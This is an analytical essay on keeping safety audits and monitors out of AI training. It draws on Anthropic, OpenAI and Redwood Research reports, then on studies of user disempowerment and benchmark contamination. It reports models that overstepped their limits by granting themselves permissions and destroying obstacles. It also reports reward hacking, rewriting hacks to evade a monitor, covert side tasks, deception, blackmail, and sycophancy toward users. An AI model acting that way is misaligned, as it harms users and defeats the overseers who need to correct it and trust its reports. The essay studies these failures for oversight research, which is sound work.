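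In early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself extra permissions, destroyed things to get round an obstacle, or did more than anyone had asked. Anthropic responded with new training tasks that penalise this behaviour. Staff designed the tasks to differ from the company's evaluations and didn't check them against any evaluation as they worked. The tasks reward the model only for avoiding the behaviour, not for finishing the job, so it gains nothing by misbehaving covertly. This avoids the conflict between rewards that led to hidden cheating in OpenAI's experiment.

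The most worrying behaviour was discovered in everyday use, not in the evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges that it wasn't aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. Keeping a test out of training protects what the test measures, but doesn't extend it to situations that nobody thought to include.

### How findings still reach training

Anthropic acknowledges that audits and monitors indirectly inform its training, because staff sometimes act on what they find. These measurements therefore aren't fully withheld under the strict definition used here, which counts repeated adjustment as one of the four routes into training. Separating them from training still reduces how much information reaches the model. If an audit can report 32 problems and staff learn only which one occurred, they receive at most 5 bits of information. A reward that scores millions of attempts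 gives the model far more to learn from.

Data filtering is a less obvious way for a monitor to influence training. Anthropic monitors attempts during reinforcement learning and uses the same tools to filter data for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it doesn't train directly against these monitors, but the filtering still affects which examples the model imitates. It probably applies much less optimisation pressure than a reward would, but an auditor who wanted a strictly withheld monitor would still need a different one.

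The effects of an exposure can also pass to later models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. That chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If an assistant learned to score well on an influence indicator, its successors could inherit the habit even if their own training never used the indicator.

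Anthropic also tested how much its monitoring depends on being withheld. It took transcripts of reward hacking (attempts to earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the task) that the monitor reliably caught, and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect. When the model had one attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still flagged every kind of hack often enough for staff to treat it as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped below that level.

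Anthropic considers the test with 50 edits unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against the monitor. This is a fair point as long as the monitor stays withheld, and the test shows how much depends on withholding it. The monitor also missed some undisguised hacks. It didn't reliably detect when a model did only the graded part of a task. An influence audit could similarly fail to detect an assistant that consulted users only about the decisions the audit counts.

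### Accidental exposures at Anthropic

While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic made a technical error that gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a training task). The error affected graphical interface tasks, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the chain of thought reached preference models, which predict how people would rate an answer. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

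Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at reasoning opaquely or keeping secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test where a model has to complete a side task without being detected, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for previous models. The rise is small, and a more capable model might have improved even without the error.

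This wasn't the first such error. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a separate fault in the training of Opus 4.6. That fault affected less than 0.01% of samples, but most of them came near the end of training, where Redwood thinks they may have had more influence. An older model, Claude Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to prevent this.

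Redwood guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It also notes that Anthropic's safety case for these models didn't rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting it wasn't a top priority. Redwood expects Anthropic to be more careful with the measurements its safety claims depend on. An influence indicator that wasn't used in release decisions would probably get as little protection as the chain of thought did.

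### OpenAI's accidental grading

In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system that automatically detects when reasoning has entered the reward, ran it on past training, and found several cases. Redwood, an outside organisation that follows these questions closely, had been unable to tell from the models' behaviour.

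Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used language models as graders, whose scores contributed to the reward. Some graders could see the reasoning of the models they were grading. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with this access scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete records of a model's attempts).

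As evidence that this had done little harm, OpenAI reported that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the company's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its monitorability, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern from the exposure. A large effect would probably have shown up in one of these measurements, but a rare one might not. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered its score only in those, the lower scores would affect 0.1% of 1.5% of trajectories, or 15 in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication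 error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without giving it up, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would change noticeably.

OpenAI's test wasn't sensitive enough to rule out that seeing the reasoning slightly changed the graders' decisions. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two sets of graders without access agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. Redwood Research points out that those two sets might disagree 3% of the time, so a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning could go unnoticed.

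Even a weak effect might matter because the training was so large. OpenAI keeps the scale secret, but the reviewer supposes the training might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the affected graders scored 1.5% of those tokens, and the reasoning changed their verdict 1% of the time, the changed verdicts would cover 1.5 billion tokens. The reviewer thinks this could be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability. The estimate assumes that a weak signal over many trajectories has the same effect as a strong signal over proportionally fewer. The reviewer presents this assumption only as a reasonable approximation.

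OpenAI ran several experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and they didn't produce substantial changes. The reviewer found this convincing for the properties that OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But training may affect rare admissions at a different rate from general writing style. The reviewer put the chance that the exposure had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly concerning at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but monitors would have lost earlier evidence that the model had such goals.

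An influence indicator could lose evidence in the same way. Its average score might stay accurate even if it stopped detecting a rare but serious pattern, such as an assistant that isolates a few vulnerable users from other advice. Building faulty assistants to test the indicator, as suggested earlier, would help only if some of them showed that pattern.

According to the reviewer, the conclusion looks very reasonable if readers assume that undisclosed details support OpenAI's account, but it isn't convincing at all if they assume that OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure them. OpenAI had shared a draft with Redwood and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. A regulator that relied on a withheld indicator would need access to more of the evidence than the public gets.

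Redwood Research considers it plausible that transcripts inherited from earlier models, or spillover from rewards on final outputs, affect monitorability more than accidental grading of the reasoning does. It therefore warns against focusing too much on keeping the reasoning out of the reward.

### Checks that would find an exposure

Redwood proposes two checks that need no new technology. In the simpler one, a person reads 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code or preference model received. The person has to know that the chain of thought shouldn't be there. Redwood Research thinks this would probably have caught the error that affected 8% of episodes, but that the one affecting less than 0.01% would have been harder to find. The binomial formula shows how large the difference is:

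| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

These figures are for random samples from the whole of training. If exposures cluster near the end, a reviewer can find them sooner by sampling more heavily there, as Redwood suggests.

The other check can run automatically on many more episodes. A developer takes a finished attempt, changes only the chain of thought, and scores the attempt again. If the reward changes by more than it does when the unchanged attempt is rescored, the reward depends on the reasoning. The result would be unclear if a grader saw the reasoning but gave it little weight, as OpenAI's graders seem to have done. A drastic change, such as inserting a confession of cheating, should make any effect easier to detect.

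A developer could adapt this check for a withheld influence indicator by replacing the indicator's scores with random numbers in a copy of the training system and seeing whether any reward, filtered dataset or ranking of versions changed. This would cover every automated route by which the scores could affect training. It wouldn't detect an engineer who changed the training tasks because of what they read in the audit, so the developer would also need a record of who saw the scores and what they changed afterwards.

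Redwood Research estimates that someone could have noticed Anthropic's larger error in a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It calls these estimates speculative because it doesn't know how Anthropic organises its work. But even if the work took ten times as long, it would cost little compared with training a frontier model, so the more likely obstacle is that nobody has the job of checking for these errors.

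### The dispute over Claude 4

Developers can also expose a test deliberately by using it to decide when a model is ready. A dispute over Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 concerned this practice. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests, and this one was Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment.

A critic objected that Anthropic had run the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. If a company keeps training a model until it passes most of the tests and then releases it, the released model will pass whether or not it is safe. It might have recognised the tests and deceived the testers, it might have learned to behave only in the situations the tests covered, or it might be a lucky version that would fail other tests of the same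 kind. Apollo Research had tested an early snapshot and advised against deploying it because it deceived people so often, but didn't test the version that Anthropic released.

Several of the report's authors replied. One said that most of the assessment was an active search for prompts that would make the model misbehave, rather than a fixed set of tests, so the model had less to memorise. The same author conceded that the same problem could still arise, because a company could keep training until its best search found nothing, but said the team hadn't pushed this cycle of searching and training very hard. It had made no targeted attempt to stop the model from using blackmail, because it didn't understand the cause and thought that training on near-copies of the test would be too narrow a fix.

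The author first made a similar claim about the model's tendency to take too much initiative, but withdrew it because the team had tried to reduce that tendency. The correction was small, but it suggests that even people who worked on an assessment may not remember which of its findings affected training, so a developer needs to record this at the time.

Another author described the stopping rule differently, saying that the team continued until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. If one evaluation had strongly influenced training, the team gave more weight to others. It did not deliberately reserve any evaluation for the end. The author also argued that a deceptive model would probably have made a mistake in front of the testers earlier in its development.

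The authors stressed that the assessment wasn't a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. They thought the model was safe mainly because it wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and one of them agreed that the methods wouldn't be enough for future models that could hide their intentions. Repeated testing until release does seem to be a form of selection, as the critic argued, though the authors may well be right that they applied little of it. Outsiders can't judge how much selection there was without knowing how many rounds of testing took place and what changed after each.

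### The cost of acting on a finding

Suppose a developer keeps testing new versions until it releases one, and each version has a 10% chance of leaving users with real influence over decisions. An influence audit passes every version that does, but mistakenly passes 10% of those that don't.

| What the developer does | Chance of releasing a good version | Chance of releasing a bad version | Chance of releasing nothing |
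|---|---|---|---|
| Builds one version and stops | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| Builds new versions until one passes | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Does the same, but bad versions now pass half the time | 18% | 82% | 0% |

In the first two rows, a version that passes has the same 47% chance of being bad, so repeated testing hasn't made the audit less accurate. But the developer now releases a bad version about five times as often, because it no longer stops after a failed audit. In the third row, the audit has also become less accurate. This could happen if staff learn from each failure what the audit checks, and then fix that instead of the underlying problem.

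An auditor should ask how many versions failed before one passed. A long series of failures suggests the developer rarely produces good versions, so a pass deserves more suspicion. The number of attempts won't show whether staff have started to fix only what the audit checks. To find that out, the auditor would need to examine the passing version with a method staff haven't seen.

The critic of the Claude 4 assessment wanted Anthropic to run some evaluations only once, on the final version, but acknowledged that even these would guide development if the company tried to fix a model that failed. The critic more modestly proposed using some evaluations much less often than others. Fresh data can also help, as in the work on adaptive data analysis, but they don't hide the method, so a developer that has failed the same kind of influence audit five times will know roughly what to expect from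 the sixth.

Refusing to act on audits would be worse than losing their findings as independent tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what a developer can gain by acting on a finding. While trying out a model designed for long tasks, employees saw failures that the existing evaluations had missed, and the company paused access. It turned the failures into new evaluations and worked to improve the model. According to OpenAI, better results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use.

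The new evaluations had the same role as the recreated problems in Anthropic's split. Once OpenAI had used them to improve the model, a good score on them was no longer independent evidence that the model was safe. But the company could still compare the score with the model's behaviour in real use. A developer that wanted to use an influence audit in development would first need to arrange a similar outside check.

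### Changes in practice since 2025

Anthropic's practice seems to have become stricter. In 2025 its staff had not deliberately set aside any evaluation until the end, but by April 2026 it treated all its audits and monitoring as held out. It has also started publishing its exposures in some detail. It gives the passages it removed from the public version to an internal team that tests its claims, and plans to show them to some external reviewers.

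OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers across the industry should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company regards full safety cases as a long-term aim and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines also recommend that automated graders not see a model's reasoning and that developers store transcripts in a form nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such records would let an investigator find out afterwards what a grader had received. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once a model is in use.

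They also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds above which a developer would have to stop. These thresholds may create a new way for the measure to influence training. If a run exceeds the limit and staff adjust it until it passes, the staff are selecting for a low score on test recognition. As with o3, a lower score might mean only that the model no longer wrote such thoughts down.

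By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI measures monitorability both during training and before deployment. Measuring during training can reveal a decline early enough to find the cause. But staff will also know the score while they can still change the training, so only the rule they follow can keep it out of their decisions.

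OpenAI has also added monitorability results to the system cards of four earlier models and released test datasets and code so that other developers can run the same measurements on their own models. Publishing the tests makes results comparable, but it also makes it easier for developers to train on the tests, by accident or on purpose. Some of the tests rely on private or restricted data, which should be easier to protect.

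### Whether anyone withholds a measure of human influence

No developer appears to have reported withholding a measure of human influence from training. The measurements that Anthropic and OpenAI describe are of misbehaviour by the model, such as cheating, deception or exceeding its permissions, or of how well people can monitor its reasoning. An assistant could do well on all of these and still leave people with less influence, for example if its advice were so convenient that they stopped making their own decisions.

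The closest thing in these records to a withheld measure of human influence is a check that Anthropic ran on its training tasks. Anthropic scored each task on whether it encouraged the model to pursue goals in the wider world, and on whether gaining power, resources or influence would help the model earn reward. No task scored highly, and staff found nothing worrying when they examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. But this check is about the model's influence rather than people's, and a task could give the model no reason to seek power while still teaching it to make choices for its users. The check also isn't withheld from training decisions, since its purpose is to find tasks that might need to be changed or removed before training.

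Anthropic could apply its three-part split to an indicator based on the patterns of disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues looked for in real conversations. The company would have to decide early whether to use the indicator for audits or training. Once a classifier has filtered one model's training data, later models that learn from that model's transcripts may inherit the effect, and removing the classifier from the code wouldn't be enough to make it independent again.

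## Measurements of human influence in deployed AI

The disempowerment patterns that Anthropic could include in an audit come from the first large-scale study of how real AI conversations affect people's control over their own choices. In that study, Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service.

### Beliefs, values and actions

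For privacy reasons, the researchers could examine only single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone's life over time. They instead asked whether someone is empowered within their present situation, however limited. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

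The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly tell this person that the land is only scrub. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above conservation when they don't really see it that way. Or the person might know the facts and care about the forest, but submit an AI-drafted public comment that doesn't express their position. Neither losing a skill nor deferring to someone else counts in itself.

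This definition doesn't quite measure how far outcomes depend on what people want. Suppose a user asks for a break-up message, sends it word for word, and later feels that it wasn't really from them. The assistant would score perfectly on an audit that checks whether outcomes follow requests, but under this definition the user was disempowered. People who see clearly and act on their values also count as empowered, even if they change nothing. The definition therefore covers whether people's choices are their own, and an auditor would need another measure of whether those choices have any effect.

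A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these harms. They rated each conversation from none to severe on three scales, for distortion of beliefs, value judgments and actions. For example, confirming a user's delusion is severe on the belief scale, and letting a user hand over many decisions in different areas of life is severe on the action scale. Four more scales cover circumstances that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability.

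### Rates and their uncertainty

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, first screened the 1,499,397 conversations and removed those with little relevance, such as routine coding. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on all the scales.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 |

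Anthropic reported that mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they regretted something they had done on the AI's advice. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice don't always return to tell the AI.

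To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. In a separate sample of 5,000 conversations, the initial screening removed about 12% of those that the full classifier rated moderate or severe on any scale.

Fifty conversations are too few to establish the rate of something this rare. Severe distortion of beliefs appeared in about 1,140 conversations, roughly 1% of those that passed the screening. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated 1% of harmless conversations as severe, errors alone could produce nearly that many. At that rate, a check of 50 harmless conversations would have about a 60% chance of finding no such error. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise. An auditor could still use the classifier to compare models or months, provided its error rate stays about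 the same.

Comparisons also have to account for what people use AI for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up around 40% of use, so if coding moved to a different product, the overall rate on Claude.ai would rise even if Claude's behavior didn't change. An auditor should therefore report the rate for each subject separately.

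Anthropic emphasises that users usually asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and accepted it with little resistance. In the most common pattern of action distortion, Claude wrote complete scripts for personal messages or plans for major decisions. A fall in human influence could therefore come from changes in what people ask for as well as in the model.

### A rise in both approval and disempowerment

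Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers looked for a trend in 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over this period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase continued over several months, so the new models can't fully explain it.

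High-risk subjects became more common, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. Better models may also have led to fewer complaints about simple failures, which would have made other kinds of conversation a larger share of the sample.

The approval rate, which rose from 75.7% to 83.6% over the same period, allows a rough check of this last explanation. If fewer complaints were the only cause of that rise, about 9.5 of every 100 ratings must have disappeared, all of them thumbs down. Every remaining kind of conversation would then have its share of the sample grow by about a tenth, so a rate of 2% would become 2.2%. Fewer complaints could therefore explain the whole rise in approval, but only a small rise in disempowerment potential.

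These ratings are also the evidence that users tend to like such conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs up than average on all three scales. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the advice and regretted it. But users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Approval ratings can't reveal this sort of harm, and interviews might miss it too.

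### Whether preference models favour disempowerment

The researchers also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict people's ratings, favours disempowering answers. They invented 360 conversations that tended to provoke such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each. They used the preference model to choose the best response from larger and larger groups, which made the selection stronger. The share of disempowering answers among the chosen responses barely changed.

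This preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, didn't prefer disempowering ones, as users appeared to, but it didn't discourage them either. Choosing the best of 32 responses applies weaker optimisation pressure than reinforcement learning, and the invented conversations weren't typical of real use.

One example shows how fine the distinction can be. A tired user with a deadline, who hadn't eaten, asked the AI to decide what to do next. The preference model scored a response that told the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes at 0.84. It scored another at −0.14 that gave much the same advice but ended with a question about what seemed doable. The researchers' grader, another language model, classed the first response as disempowering. The researchers acknowledge that the grader sometimes classed responses with identical advice differently only because one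 added a phrase like "but you know best". A developer that trained against this grader might get a model that adds the phrase without otherwise changing its responses.

### What this means for a withheld indicator

The researchers built their classifier for this study, so the models they examined had presumably not been trained against it. Those models had been trained partly on human feedback. If such training makes people less empowered, a classifier kept out of training could remain valid while detecting more disempowerment. The study doesn't establish that this happened. The ratings suggest that training on approval makes models more disempowering, while the preference-model test suggests that other training goals offset most of this effect.

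The conversations the classifier flagged had higher user ratings than the others. This is encouraging, because a classifier that simply matched users' tastes would have flagged conversations with lower ratings. But some of its errors may still be related to approval. Opus 4.5 was also trained partly on human feedback, and nearly all the conversations it rated came from itself or closely related models. If feedback trained them all to treat confident reassurance as kindness, Opus 4.5 might miss this fault in the others. An auditor could guard against this by having people and another company's model rate a sample of conversations from each new version.

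A larger threat to the indicator is that developers will want to train on it. Sharma and colleagues recommend preference models that include empowerment as a training signal. They have also published the classifier's instructions, so any developer could try this.

Anthropic has already used a closely related measurement in this way. It later sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 to study how people ask Claude for personal guidance. A classifier checked for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, by assessing whether Claude was willing to push back, hold its position when challenged, keep praise in proportion and speak frankly (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

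Anthropic then made training data on relationship guidance for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and less often in other areas too. Users probably benefited. But in the December study, Claude most often distorted beliefs through sycophantic agreement, so a better score on the scale for beliefs is now weaker evidence of a general improvement. The scale for actions may be less affected, because an assistant can be frank and still write all of someone's messages for them.

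### HumanAgencyBench

An auditor can send every model the same invented requests instead of observing real conversations. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) did this with 25 language models in *HumanAgencyBench*, using 500 tests for each of six behaviours they expect to support people's agency.

| Behaviour | What the user does in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
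| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a paragraph that contains one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Invites the AI to be a partner or a professional adviser | 33.0% |

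GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate tests for each behaviour, and the researchers used automatic methods to select 500 good and varied ones. Another model, o3, graded each response by starting from 10 points and deducting for faults. In the learning tests, for example, a response loses 7 points for giving away the answer.

The researchers also had 468 people rate 900 of the responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. People differ over what supports agency. For example, an experienced user may want an immediate answer instead of a clarifying question, and some people want an AI companion. The scores therefore measure conduct that the researchers consider supportive, and don't show whether anyone gained influence.

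The benchmark did detect one change that fits the December study. Claude 3.5 models scored 89 to 94% on maintaining social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored 12 to 24%. The first Claude 4 models came out shortly before disempowerment potential rose most sharply in the feedback data. Because the two measurements were designed separately, their agreement is better evidence than either alone. However, each benchmark test is a single message, whereas many of the worst real conversations ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges.

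### Whether a public benchmark can be withheld

The tests, grading rules and code for HumanAgencyBench are public. A developer can still keep the benchmark out of a model's training by removing the files from its training data, avoiding using the score for selection, and running the benchmark once on the finished model. The benchmark would then be withheld from that model's training, even if a competitor trained on it. But outsiders would have to take the developer's word for this or examine its records.

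Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers shouldn't use the benchmark's scores as optimisation targets, but they can't enforce this. Training on the benchmark probably didn't affect their original results, because developers had released the models before the paper appeared in September 2025. Twelve of the older models scored below 10% on asking clarifying questions, while four of the newest scored between 62% and 81%. Something other than training on the benchmark must explain that difference. If a model from 2026 made a similar jump, nobody could tell whether training on the benchmark had caused it without looking at how the developer trained the model.

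An auditor could use the published code to generate new tests, so that a model couldn't succeed by memorising the old ones. But a developer could use the same code to generate thousands of similar tests for training. Varying the form of the requests might reveal whether a model had learned to do well only on tests like these. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet model scored 67% on asking clarifying questions, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit. A developer that wants a withheld version of the tests would do better to have an independent auditor write new tests and grading rules and keep both private.

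### Measures of a whole society

None of this would show whether people are losing influence over the economy or the state. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content people still create. For politics, they would examine AI's role in legal processes and policy, and whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

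A single developer could hardly train a model on AI's share of GDP, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt and this measure might be reported only four times a year for an entire country. To choose among eight versions of a model by this measure, the developer would have to release each one into a separate, comparable economy.

But companies can game some of these measures without training a model. If a government tracked the share of corporate decisions made mainly by AI, a company that sells purchasing software could add an approval button for managers so that the AI's decisions counted as human ones. A hospital could do the same by requiring a doctor's signature on every AI recommendation.

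National figures also react slowly, partly because people can lose authority before they lose income. A firm might let AI choose its suppliers for years before it cuts any purchasing staff. Kulveit and colleagues note that firms and workers may stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect AI to take over a task. Spending on training might therefore fall before labour's share of income does, though such spending also falls for unrelated reasons. Kulveit and colleagues also ask at what point a loss of influence becomes critical. Until that point is known, a slow indicator might change too late to serve as a warning.

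Adoption figures also can't separate helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence. Two insurers could both have AI settle 80% of their claims. Managers at one might be able to change the rules and see different settlements the next day, while nobody at the other understands the system well enough to change it.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests supplementing such figures with interviews and other social research. Interviews would probably reveal the problem at the second insurer, whose staff know that they can't change anything. They would work less well with people who are content because they haven't noticed a loss, like the users who acted on false beliefs and still gave good ratings. Researchers could also record how often the changes managers ask for take effect, and how long they take. This would measure influence more directly, but firms would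 have to share their records.

The table compares these indicators with two audits suggested earlier, one that varies what test users want and one that counts reversed decisions. The reaction times are rough estimates.

| Indicator | Evidence | Who computes it | Who could train on it, and how | Public? | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment classifier | Real conversations | Developer, or an auditor with access | Any developer, through all four routes | Instructions yes, conversations no | Days or weeks |
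| HumanAgencyBench | Replies to 3,000 invented requests | Anyone with access to the model | Any developer, through all four routes | Yes | Days after a new model appears |
| Audit that varies what users want | Whether outcomes change with the request | Auditor | A developer that knows the method, by rewarding success on similar tasks | The auditor can keep the tests private | Days after a new model appears |
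| Reversed decisions | How often people undo what an assistant decided | Deployer | Deployer, by choosing among versions or adjusting the product | Usually not | Months |
| Human share of popular content | Samples of what people watch, read and hear | Researchers or platforms | Platforms, by adjusting their recommendation systems | Totals could be | Months |
| Corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Company records and surveys | Researchers or statistical offices | Hard for one developer, but software companies could adjust their products | Totals could be | A year or more |
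| AI's share of GDP | National accounts | Statistical offices | No single developer in practice | Yes | Years |

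## What happened to other tests that many parties tried to pass

Many organisations have had a strong reason to score well on coding benchmarks and school tests, but not yet on any of these indicators. In some cases, researchers could compare scores on such a test with scores on a similar one that nobody was preparing for, and so estimate how much of a rise was real.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

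SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI developers began using in August 2024 to compare how well their models write software. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and its own fix has to pass hidden automatic tests. An earlier version from 2023 had many faulty tasks, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept the best 500.

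In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two problems. The first is that many tests were faulty from the start. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task never specified, such as a function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

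These percentages apply only to the hardest tasks. But 59.4% of those 138 tasks is 82, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every other task would score 83.6%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

The other problem is that models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks, and Google's model did this for one task from its identification number alone. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorized. This could have happened without anyone cheating, because the projects are public and AI developers train on public code.

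Each problem makes the other worse. If a test demands a name that the task never mentions, a model can pass only by guessing the name or remembering it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting that the hidden test required. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2 percentage points of the score, and the best score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. Memory could therefore explain much of the apparent progress, although earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

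The benchmark had lasted about 18 months. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, after similar questioning turned up fewer and milder cases of memorisation. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken. So new tasks can reduce memorisation and still have faulty tests. HumanAgencyBench's public tests could likewise end up in training data without anyone deciding to train on them.

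### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

A benchmark can avoid memorised answers by using new questions every time. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people type in their own questions, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a rating for each model. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may still overfit to the formats and subjects popular there.

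*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found a different weakness in the site, which let a small group of companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. In a simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a model would win about 64% of votes against one rated 100 points lower. The researchers also submitted several versions of their own to the real site, and found that this could raise the best score even when the versions were identical or nearly so.

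This is the same effect as choosing the best of 100 assistants by their audit scores, except that outsiders don't know how many versions each company tried. Readers can discount a score if they know it is the best of ten, but they couldn't do this if companies could commission influence audits in private and publish only the ones they liked. An auditor could prevent this by registering every audit publicly before anyone knows the result.

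### Benchmarks with unpublished items

Some benchmarks keep their items private, but someone still has to hold the items and run models on them, and who has access varies. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning puzzles, describes one of its sets as semi-private. It tests commercial models on this set through the developers' own servers, so a developer could in principle record the items. OpenAI funded much of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and had access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch held some back. Neither arrangement proves that anyone misused the items.

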